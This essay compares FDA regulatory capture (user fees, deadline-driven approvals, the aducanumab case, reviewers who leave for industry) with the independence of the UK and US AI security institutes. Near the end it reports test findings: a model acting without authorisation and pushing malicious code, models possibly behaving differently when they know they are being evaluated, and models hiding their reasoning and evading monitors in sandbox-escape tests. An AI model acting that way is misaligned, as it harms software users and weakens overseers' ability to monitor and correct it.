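The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Researchers disagree about how much the fees contributed. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 15 studies they could find for *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*. In one, from 2003, the Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that every 100 extra staff cut approval times by 3.3 months. They concluded that the FDA could have achieved nearly all the improvement by redirecting its existing funds. A year later, the economist Mary Olson found that the fee system had cut review times by 34% even after allowing for the extra resources, which suggests that the deadlines mattered too.

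Olson also found that before the fees began, the FDA reviewed applications from large, research-heavy companies faster than those from other companies, and that this advantage shrank afterward. If the biggest payers had captured the agency, one would expect their advantage to have grown. The finding doesn't rule out a subtler kind of capture, since every company gained from faster reviews.

Patients also gained, at least from drugs that worked, because the average review time fell by 14 months. If a hypothetical drug prevents 1,000 deaths a year, having it 14 months sooner prevents nearly 1,200 more deaths. American Action Forum's *Primer*, a think tank's defence of the system, credits the fees with earlier access to many new treatments and better monitoring of drugs already on sale.

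However, approving a useless drug 14 months sooner saves no lives and exposes patients to side effects for longer. Ten of the 15 studies that Forrest and colleagues reviewed used speed as their main measure, so it is unclear how much patients benefited overall.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Carpenter and two colleagues reported a possible harm from the deadlines. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline had a 14% chance of such a problem, compared with 3% for other drugs.

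The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce the numbers. One of its deputy directors, Douglas Throckmorton, also pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

Carpenter published a correction that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted missing "four or five" black box warnings, but said the FDA's records were also missing some. Carpenter also put the raw data online. The new figures, for 1993 to 2005, were 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others.

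Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. With numbers that small, a few mistakes can change the result a lot, and the correction cut the ratio between the two groups from nearly 5 down to 3. The pattern remained, but it has two plausible explanations. Reviewers may have rushed to meet the deadline, or drugs with worrying side effects may take longer to review, so that more of them are still under review when the deadline arrives.

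Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with a larger set of approvals and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, objected that this analysis left out obvious confounding variables and used data with several clear errors. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had a stake in the outcome, but the first study's errors had been real. Rushed reviews probably let some problems through, though nobody has settled how many.

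No law obliges the FDA to meet its deadlines. Joel Lexchin, a drug policy researcher, told Demasi that reviewers may have feared the agency would lose revenue if they ran late. In 2008 Carpenter and colleagues recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", according to Psychiatric Times. A government could apply that advice to AI by charging developers a compulsory levy without letting them negotiate the timetable. At present an AI institute receives no such fee but still faces a deadline, because the developer picks the launch date. The FDA, by contrast, can miss its deadline and keep the drug off the market while it finishes the review.

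### Aducanumab

In 2019 more than six million Americans had Alzheimer's disease, and no available drug altered its course. That March, the biotechnology company Biogen stopped two large trials of a drug called aducanumab after an independent analysis found that they were unlikely to succeed. Two months later, Biogen's head of research discussed the results with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, at a conference in Philadelphia. Dunn suggested a formal meeting, and at that meeting in June the FDA and Biogen agreed to reanalyse the data together in a "working group".

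*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report from the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, gives the fullest account of what followed. (Aduhelm is the drug's brand name.) Over the next year, FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, and investigators found no official record of 66 calls and exchanges. The FDA's statisticians joined the working group at first, but after they raised concerns about the analyses, their colleagues stopped inviting them.

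Biogen applied for approval in July 2020. The FDA then had to brief a committee of outside experts. The agency and the company normally write separate documents for this, but this time they wrote one together. FDA staff showed Biogen drafts of the agency's responses to the company's arguments and asked Biogen to move a paragraph written by the FDA into the company's section. The statisticians received a draft two or three days before their comments were due.

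The document leaned towards approval, but when the committee met in November, none of its 11 members recommended it. They didn't think one successful trial was enough when the other had failed. In April 2021 a council of the FDA's own experts also viewed approval unfavourably.

The FDA then switched to "accelerated approval", which allows it to approve a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Aducanumab reduced amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency decided that this was enough. The FDA had written in its published guidance that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for using amyloid in this way, and Dunn had told the outside advisers in November that the agency wasn't doing so. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021 without consulting the advisers again and despite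 the dissent of the director of its statistics office. Three advisers resigned, and one of them called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

The FDA had some defence. Senior officials from outside the neuroscience office supported the approval, partly because of new data on two similar drugs. In September 2022, Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that one of these, lecanemab, had slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people. That made the amyloid theory more believable, although it didn't show that aducanumab worked. An internal FDA review had found that the frequent contact with Biogen was appropriate, given how badly patients needed a treatment, but that the joint document was not. After the congressional report came out, the FDA said it had based the approval on its scientific evaluation of the data and had started making changes in line with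 the recommendations, Good Morning America reported.

Dunn thought one of the trials might be "a home run". The officials who worked most closely with Biogen seem to have come to share the company's hopes, and they were sometimes more enthusiastic than its staff. The trials had enrolled only people in the early stages of the disease, yet the FDA recommended a label that covered everyone with Alzheimer's. Some of Biogen's team worried that the evidence didn't support this, but the company had "NO plan to push back", according to a company document.

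User fees are hard to blame for this, because FDA officials and patients both wanted a treatment for a terrible disease. The case shows that a regulator with every legal power it needs can still lose its independence from a company by working on the company's evidence for a year. An AI institute that helps a developer design a safeguard and then judges the result runs the same risk, whether or not it has a legal right to access the model.

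Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year and hoped for annual sales of up to $18 billion. Major hospitals refused to use it, major insurers refused to pay for it, and a month after approval the FDA narrowed the label to people in the early stages of Alzheimer's. Sales in 2021 came to $3 million. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen withdrew its European application that month and soon shut down most of its sales operation for the drug. It abandoned aducanumab in 2024.

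### Reviewers who leave for industry

Many FDA drug reviewers go on to work for the drug industry. KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* describes a 2016 study of this by Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, two doctors in Oregon. They used LinkedIn and other public records to trace 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies.

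Prasad wondered whether reviewers who hope for such a job give companies the benefit of the doubt. He and Bien couldn't tell from their study, because they counted jobs and didn't examine decisions. They also couldn't include reviewers who had rejected drugs, because the FDA keeps the documents on rejections secret. The incentive could also make reviewers stricter, because a company that wants its applications to succeed has reason to hire a reviewer known for being thorough.

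Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, thought it would be very difficult for one reviewer to do something inappropriate without colleagues noticing. That is less reassuring if most of those colleagues expect to work for industry one day. *The Political Sociology of NICE*, a study of the British body that judges whether medicines are worth their price, similarly distinguishes between individuals and institutions. A job move doesn't show that an official favoured the industry, but theories of capture predict that an institution with more such moves is more likely to favour it.

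Forrest and colleagues found no study that tested whether the revolving door affects drug approvals. They warn that this isn't evidence of no effect, since such influence is hard to measure. A proper test would compare the decisions of reviewers who later joined companies with those of reviewers who stayed, including rejections as well as approvals. Without a similar comparison, it will be hard to learn much from a list of AI testers' later employers.

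There is better evidence that the rules on departing staff are weak. Internal emails show that FDA ethics staff told two officials leaving for the vaccine maker Moderna how they could still influence the agency indirectly, according to BMJ Group's *Practice highlights “critical loophole” in the revolving door*. Both had worked on covid-19 vaccine approvals. The emails show that a ban on direct lobbying still allows former officials to give advice behind the scenes, but they don't suggest that the approvals were wrong.

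### What protected the public

The FDA approved aducanumab even though its outside advisers had voted against it. Because the vote was public, hospitals and insurers probably found it easier to refuse the drug. The FDA usually follows its advisers, and when it has disagreed with them, it has more often been the more cautious of the two. It also decides when to consult them, and the share of new drugs that went before an advisory committee fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021.

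Advisers also have conflicts of interest. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites an investigation of 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on drug approvals, 66 of whom later received payments from drug companies. A 15-year study that Demasi cites found that advisers with financial ties only to the company under review were more likely to vote for its product, while a study of the FDA's cancer committee found no significant link. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA has given less attention to committee members from patient groups that drug companies help to fund.

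Neither the British nor the American AI institute asks a panel of outside experts to vote in public on its findings about a model. METR and other evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI offer a second opinion, but they work there at the companies' invitation. An institute could set up a panel without a new law if the developer let the panel see the results.

The FDA approved aducanumab over its statisticians' objections, but the memorandum it published with the approval included their director's dissent, which congressional investigators later relied on. The AI institutes' public reports give a single institutional view, so a reader can't tell whether the testers disagreed. Publishing a dissenting note would take little effort. It would also make it harder for a minister or senior official to quietly soften a finding, since the tester who made it could object in print.

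The statisticians could challenge Biogen's analysis because the FDA routinely gets data on each patient in a trial. Most of the other regulators in Demasi's comparison rely on the company's summaries. Australia's regulator, for example, acknowledged that it hadn't seen the source data from the covid-19 vaccine trials. It can ask for such data but usually doesn't, so a legal right of access does little good if a regulator lacks the staff or the inclination to use it.

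A drug regulator mostly judges experiments that the company designed and ran. An AI institute has an advantage because it runs its own tests and keeps the answers. The advantage disappears when the risk lies in how a developer uses a model internally, because then the evidence is in the developer's records.

Medicare may have done more than anyone to limit the use of aducanumab. It had its own experts and budget to protect, and it didn't have to accept the FDA's judgement. Government departments that buy AI could similarly demand evidence of their own before they sign a contract. But a buyer's refusal wouldn't stop criminals from misusing the same model.

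The public learned most of the story because people outside the FDA could obtain the documents. The campaign group Public Citizen complained about the collaboration in December 2020, which led the agency to investigate itself. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees later reviewed more than 500,000 pages from the FDA and Biogen. British MPs have had less success obtaining documents about AI, since Anthropic refused to give them METR's full report.

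## Whether the AI institutes show signs of dependence or capture

Congressional investigators could show how far the FDA's judgement on aducanumab had drifted towards Biogen's because they had the emails. Outsiders have no comparable records from the AI safety institutes, so they have to judge from what the institutes, developers and politicians do in public. Most of that has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one.

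### What would count as evidence

The clearest sign of capture would be an institute softening or withholding a finding because a developer disliked it. Avoiding research subjects that embarrass developers would be a weaker sign, since officials may have other reasons for their choices. Dependence is easier to detect. It would show if a developer cut off access after a critical report, or if an institute lost access for another reason and could no longer do much of its work.

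Critical publications are evidence against capture only if a captured institute would have been less likely to publish them. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an independent institute would publish a damaging result 80% of the time and a captured one 20% of the time. Publication then multiplies the odds that the institute is independent by four. If the finding is a general warning that developers already make, the figures might be 80% and 70%, and publication hardly changes the odds. A harsh report on one named model is therefore stronger evidence of independence than a grave statement about AI in general.

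### Early complaints about access

Doubts about the UK institute's access to models arose soon after it was set up. MPs understood that developers had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to submit new models for testing before release. In May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* that it was concerned by suggestions that the institute had been unable to get some of those models. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish the developer's reasons.

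The committee named no developers and relied on "suggestions", so its report is weak evidence of how many withheld access. At least one was cooperating by the following month, when Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. But the MPs had noticed early that the institute could not force developers to keep a promise made at a summit.

### The models withheld in September 2026

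On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences offered only to approved partners. The UK institute had not tested it. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had given access to similar American organisations.

METR, an American nonprofit, had access to the model for ten working days. It also received Anthropic's own scores on 212 benchmarks and interviewed a member of the company's staff. METR (2026) disclosed that it drafted a summary of its findings, that Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and that METR signed off the final version. The British government's testers did not see the model. METR's nationality is enough to explain why it had access and they didn't, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic prefers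 lenient testers.

The British government's public response was mild. The Cabinet Office told reporters that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", according to Jones. In 2024 MPs had wanted ministers to name companies that refused access and make them explain why, but this case became public through a newspaper. A mild response may have been the best way to regain access, but it is also what one would expect from a government that needs access it can't demand.

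On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and noted that a British official had confirmed it to Bloomberg. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic seemed to have already complied by withholding Mythos 5.1.

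A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the UK institute's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the first week of September, around the time of the model's release. American agencies may have finished with Astra by then, or the policy may have been newer or looser than the official suggested.

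It was only a request, but Anthropic had good reason to take it seriously. In June the US government had temporarily imposed export restrictions on two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 is therefore weak evidence of its opinion of the British testers.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called the reversal a big win for Britain. Accounts usually put the episode at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, it lasted 40 days, and according to Kelly, Anthropic declined to submit a second model during that time.

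The reversal also left it up to American developers whether to share models with Britain. According to The Straits Times, they could now do so without running afoul of the administration.

### Whether a firewall would have helped

Firewalls are meant to limit companies' power over public bodies, but in this case the pressure came from a government, so banning gifts, shareholdings or joint papers would have made no difference. A full tobacco-style firewall would have prevented the loss of early access only by ruling out such access from the start. A British law requiring access would probably not have helped either, because the companies would have obeyed their own government.

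The episode shows that the institute depends on developers to offer their models, and that the developers in turn need Washington not to object. The director in the earlier example, who softened a report for fear of losing access to one company's models, would now also have to guess how the White House might react. A finding that embarrassed American officials, such as a serious flaw their own testers had missed, could be as risky to publish as one that embarrassed OpenAI.

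An institute can reduce this risk by doing more work that doesn't rely on early access. Open models trailed closed ones in hacking skills by six to ten months through most of 2025, and the AI Security Institute now puts the gap at four to seven months. Testers shut out of a closed model could therefore study similar hacking abilities within months, in a model that anyone can download. That is a poor substitute, because the closed model would have been in use all that time, but it limits how far behind the testers would fall.

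Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to move some of its effort in this direction. They suggest that it help private British testing firms become trusted providers, and that it research ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They also think the institute is a plausible honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. That independence is worth more if the institute can still do useful work when one of the superpowers refuses to cooperate.

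### Burns, Sunak and Clifford

Three people with ties to Anthropic have drawn attention to the revolving door, but only one of them worked at an institute. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, became head of the US institute in spring 2026. Supporters of a firewall fear this kind of appointment because Burns would have overseen tests of a former employer's models. Burns left after four days, reportedly under pressure, and Chris Fall took over, according to Axios.

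Four days is too short a time to bias an institute towards anyone. Officials may have objected to the link with Anthropic, in which case they were applying a crude version of a staff rule, or they may have had a political reason unrelated to conflicts of interest. Either way, the episode is better evidence that politicians control the institute's leadership than that Anthropic does.

In September 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which advised on jobs taken by former ministers and senior officials, considered Rishi Sunak's paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. It found no sign that the post was a reward for past decisions. It was more worried about what might happen after he took the post, given the "ongoing debate about how to best regulate AI" and the access to government that a former prime minister could offer.

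ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) set conditions on Sunak's role at Anthropic. He may never use privileged information from his time in office. For two years after leaving office, he was not to lobby the British government or start contact with it on Anthropic's behalf, or advise on bids for government work. He had to limit his work to strategy, economics and geopolitics. Sunak told the committee he would have no contact with the government and would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

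Sunak left office in July 2024, so the two-year conditions expired in July 2026, about eight weeks before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. A separate parliamentary ban on paid lobbying applies as long as he is an MP. Nothing suggests he has broken any of these rules. But the limits on contact with government ended just as Anthropic's dealings with the UK institute became most delicate, which shows how quickly a fixed waiting period can run out in an industry of growing importance.

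A more immediate conflict involves Matt Clifford, formerly the prime minister's AI adviser, who chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research. In 2026 he accepted a position at Anthropic that Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described as a "global lobbying role", and he intended to keep the ARIA post. In the committee's letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict was too serious for recusal to solve.

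Recusal works well when a conflict affects only an occasional decision, as when a judge passes one case to a colleague. But Onwurah pointed out that much of the research ARIA funds is AI-related or uses AI, so a chair who works for an AI developer might have to recuse himself from a large part of the agency's business or take part in decisions in which his other employer has an interest.

ARIA doesn't test frontier models, and Clifford's job there is not evidence that the UK institute is captured. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that the institute develop some of its research in partnership with ARIA. If it did so while Clifford held both posts, a senior Anthropic employee would chair the institute's research partner.

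Jobs like these could also influence people who haven't taken one. A serving minister or adviser who sees two predecessors join Anthropic may start hoping for a similar job. But two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they are weak evidence about the engineers who run the tests, who have different careers and much less political influence.

### The rules for testers

The general rules for government employees apply to institute staff. In Britain, the Business Appointment Rules restrict lobbying by former civil servants as well as former ministers, and civil servants must declare shareholdings that their work could affect. American law is stricter on some points. It is a crime for federal officials to take part in a matter that affects their own finances, with exemptions for small holdings. They should normally stay out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year,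 unless their agency authorises them to take part.

U.S. law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific matter they handled. They can still advise the company behind the scenes, as FDA ethics staff told two officials who were leaving for Moderna.

These rules were made for whole governments and suit a safety institute imperfectly. A year may be long enough for an official's loyalty to a former employer to fade, but it is less likely to change which risks she takes seriously. An agency that hires many of its experts from three or four companies will also be tempted to authorise exceptions, because otherwise it may have nobody left who understands the model. British departments can borrow staff from companies too. A tester on loan from OpenAI who expected to go back would still have a conflict of interest after declaring it.

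Three well-known people are too few to show whether these rules work. Better evidence would include how many testers own shares in a developer, how often the institutes have kept someone off a test, and where former testers went to work.

### Budgets, research projects and changes of name

Neither institute relies on developers for its core budget. The UK institute has £240 million over four years, and Bloomberg described it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. The Prime Minister's Office said the November 2026 budget added £500 million for a wider set of purposes, including frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, but it gave no separate figure for the institute.

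The British institute is publicly funded, so it doesn't have to negotiate with the companies it tests for its funding, as the FDA does. The US institute is also publicly funded, but its $10 million buys much less. An institute that can't afford many engineers will need more help from the developers' engineers, so a small budget can create dependence even if it comes entirely from taxpayers.

In July 2025 the UK institute launched an international project on safeguarding AI with partners that included Anthropic, Amazon and a Canadian government body. Anthropic is therefore both a research partner of the institute and one of the companies it examines. The project may well produce useful science, but if a company contributed money or free computing power, a strict rule against company funding would forbid the arrangement. WHO-style rules might allow it for research that didn't feed into the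 standards used to judge the company's own models.

Politicians, not developers, announced the changes of name and remit. The British government presented the 2025 renaming, which took free speech and bias out of the UK institute's remit, as a way to "unleash growth". It signed its memorandum with Anthropic the same month. The timing could raise suspicion, but the institute kept biological weapons and cyberattacks in its remit, and a finding that a model helps people make weapons would probably hurt a developer far more than a finding of political bias.

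The UK institute has also studied some awkward subjects in the ordinary use of chatbots, where companies might prefer less attention. It published a large study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people, and it has worked on models that damage users' wellbeing.

In the United States, political control is easier to see. Axios reported that the Trump administration renegotiated the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI action plan. The US institute continued to test models, although people had expected early in Trump's term that it would turn from safety towards speeding up AI.

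Its publications have changed, though. In 2024, it published tests of American models jointly with the British. Under Trump, it has published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi K3, while members of Congress are still asking about its missing safety reports. American developers may be happy with a public body that draws attention to their rivals' weaknesses and says little about their own. But an administration that sees AI as a race with China would want the same thing without any lobbying. Either way, Americans learn less about the models they are most likely to use.

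### Findings that developers would not have wanted

The best evidence against capture in Britain is the UK institute's critical report on GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, which it published four days after the news of the White House request. Although the institute may have had less to fear because it was already losing access, it needed OpenAI's goodwill to get that access back and so had a reason to delay the report.

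The institute's tests also produced unfavourable results for Mythos 5, which acted without authorisation in 9 of 43 tests, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic agreed Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

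This case is a little weaker than it looks, because Mythos 5 had tried to push malicious code into a real software project, which would have been difficult to keep quiet, and Anthropic published details itself. The disagreement over newer models is stronger evidence of independence, because an institute eager to please Anthropic could have accepted the company's explanation.

In December the UK institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. When testers told them to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models were also more likely to evade a monitor that saw only their actions. These findings are unwelcome to all developers, since they all rely on monitoring to catch misbehaving agents. The paper therefore puts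 no single company at a disadvantage, and none has a special reason to retaliate.

The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), gave an even broader warning in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also thought that AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

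A body that existed to reassure the public about AI wouldn't have written the letter, but it is weak evidence of independence from developers, because some of them were saying much the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on governments in September to "pace the frontier". A critic of the industry might see the letter as a sign of cultural capture, in which government scientists have adopted the companies' view of the future. The scientists could reply that they tested the models and reached the same conclusion from the evidence.

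The letter also suited the government. Burnham asked the institute to publish it on 30 November, the day he appeared before a committee of MPs to propose international guardrails for AI. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, two days earlier. This doesn't make the warning less sincere, but it is unclear whether the institute would be free to publish a letter that contradicted the prime minister.

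Its leaders are close to ministers in other ways. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Combining the jobs gives ministers expert advice quickly, but it also means a senior figure at the institute helps shape policy that the institute's test results might later call into question.

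### What secrecy hides

The UK institute has been less open with Parliament than its blog might suggest. In July 2026 the Commons business committee asked to meet it. In September, Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and had then proposed a date during a parliamentary recess. The committee did hear from the institute that autumn. The delay could have been poor organisation by staff busy with a security incident, and it doesn't suggest that a developer was involved. But MPs are among the few outsiders who could question the testers about unpublished findings.

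Unpublished findings are the largest gap in the evidence. If an institute tests 30 models and publishes detailed results for eight, it might have held back the other results because they were dull, because they contained dangerous information, or because the developers objected. Someone who reads only the published reports can't tell which. The UK institute has published harsh findings, so it does not suppress everything unwelcome, but readers can't tell from those findings how much it leaves out.

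The terms of the testing agreements would help show whether the institutes are dependent or captured. A clause that let a developer delay a report for 60 days would matter much more than one that let it correct factual errors. Outsiders would also learn a lot from the differences between a report's draft and published versions, and from a record of tests that the institute considered and dropped. Governments could release some of this information without revealing any jailbreaks.

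A simple log of when each developer gave the institute access to each model, and for how long, would make it possible to check for retaliation. For example, if OpenAI had given the institute four weeks with its models before the report on GPT-6 Astra and only four days afterwards, that could suggest retaliation. If the time stayed the same, the institute's next director would have less reason to fear publishing a similar report.
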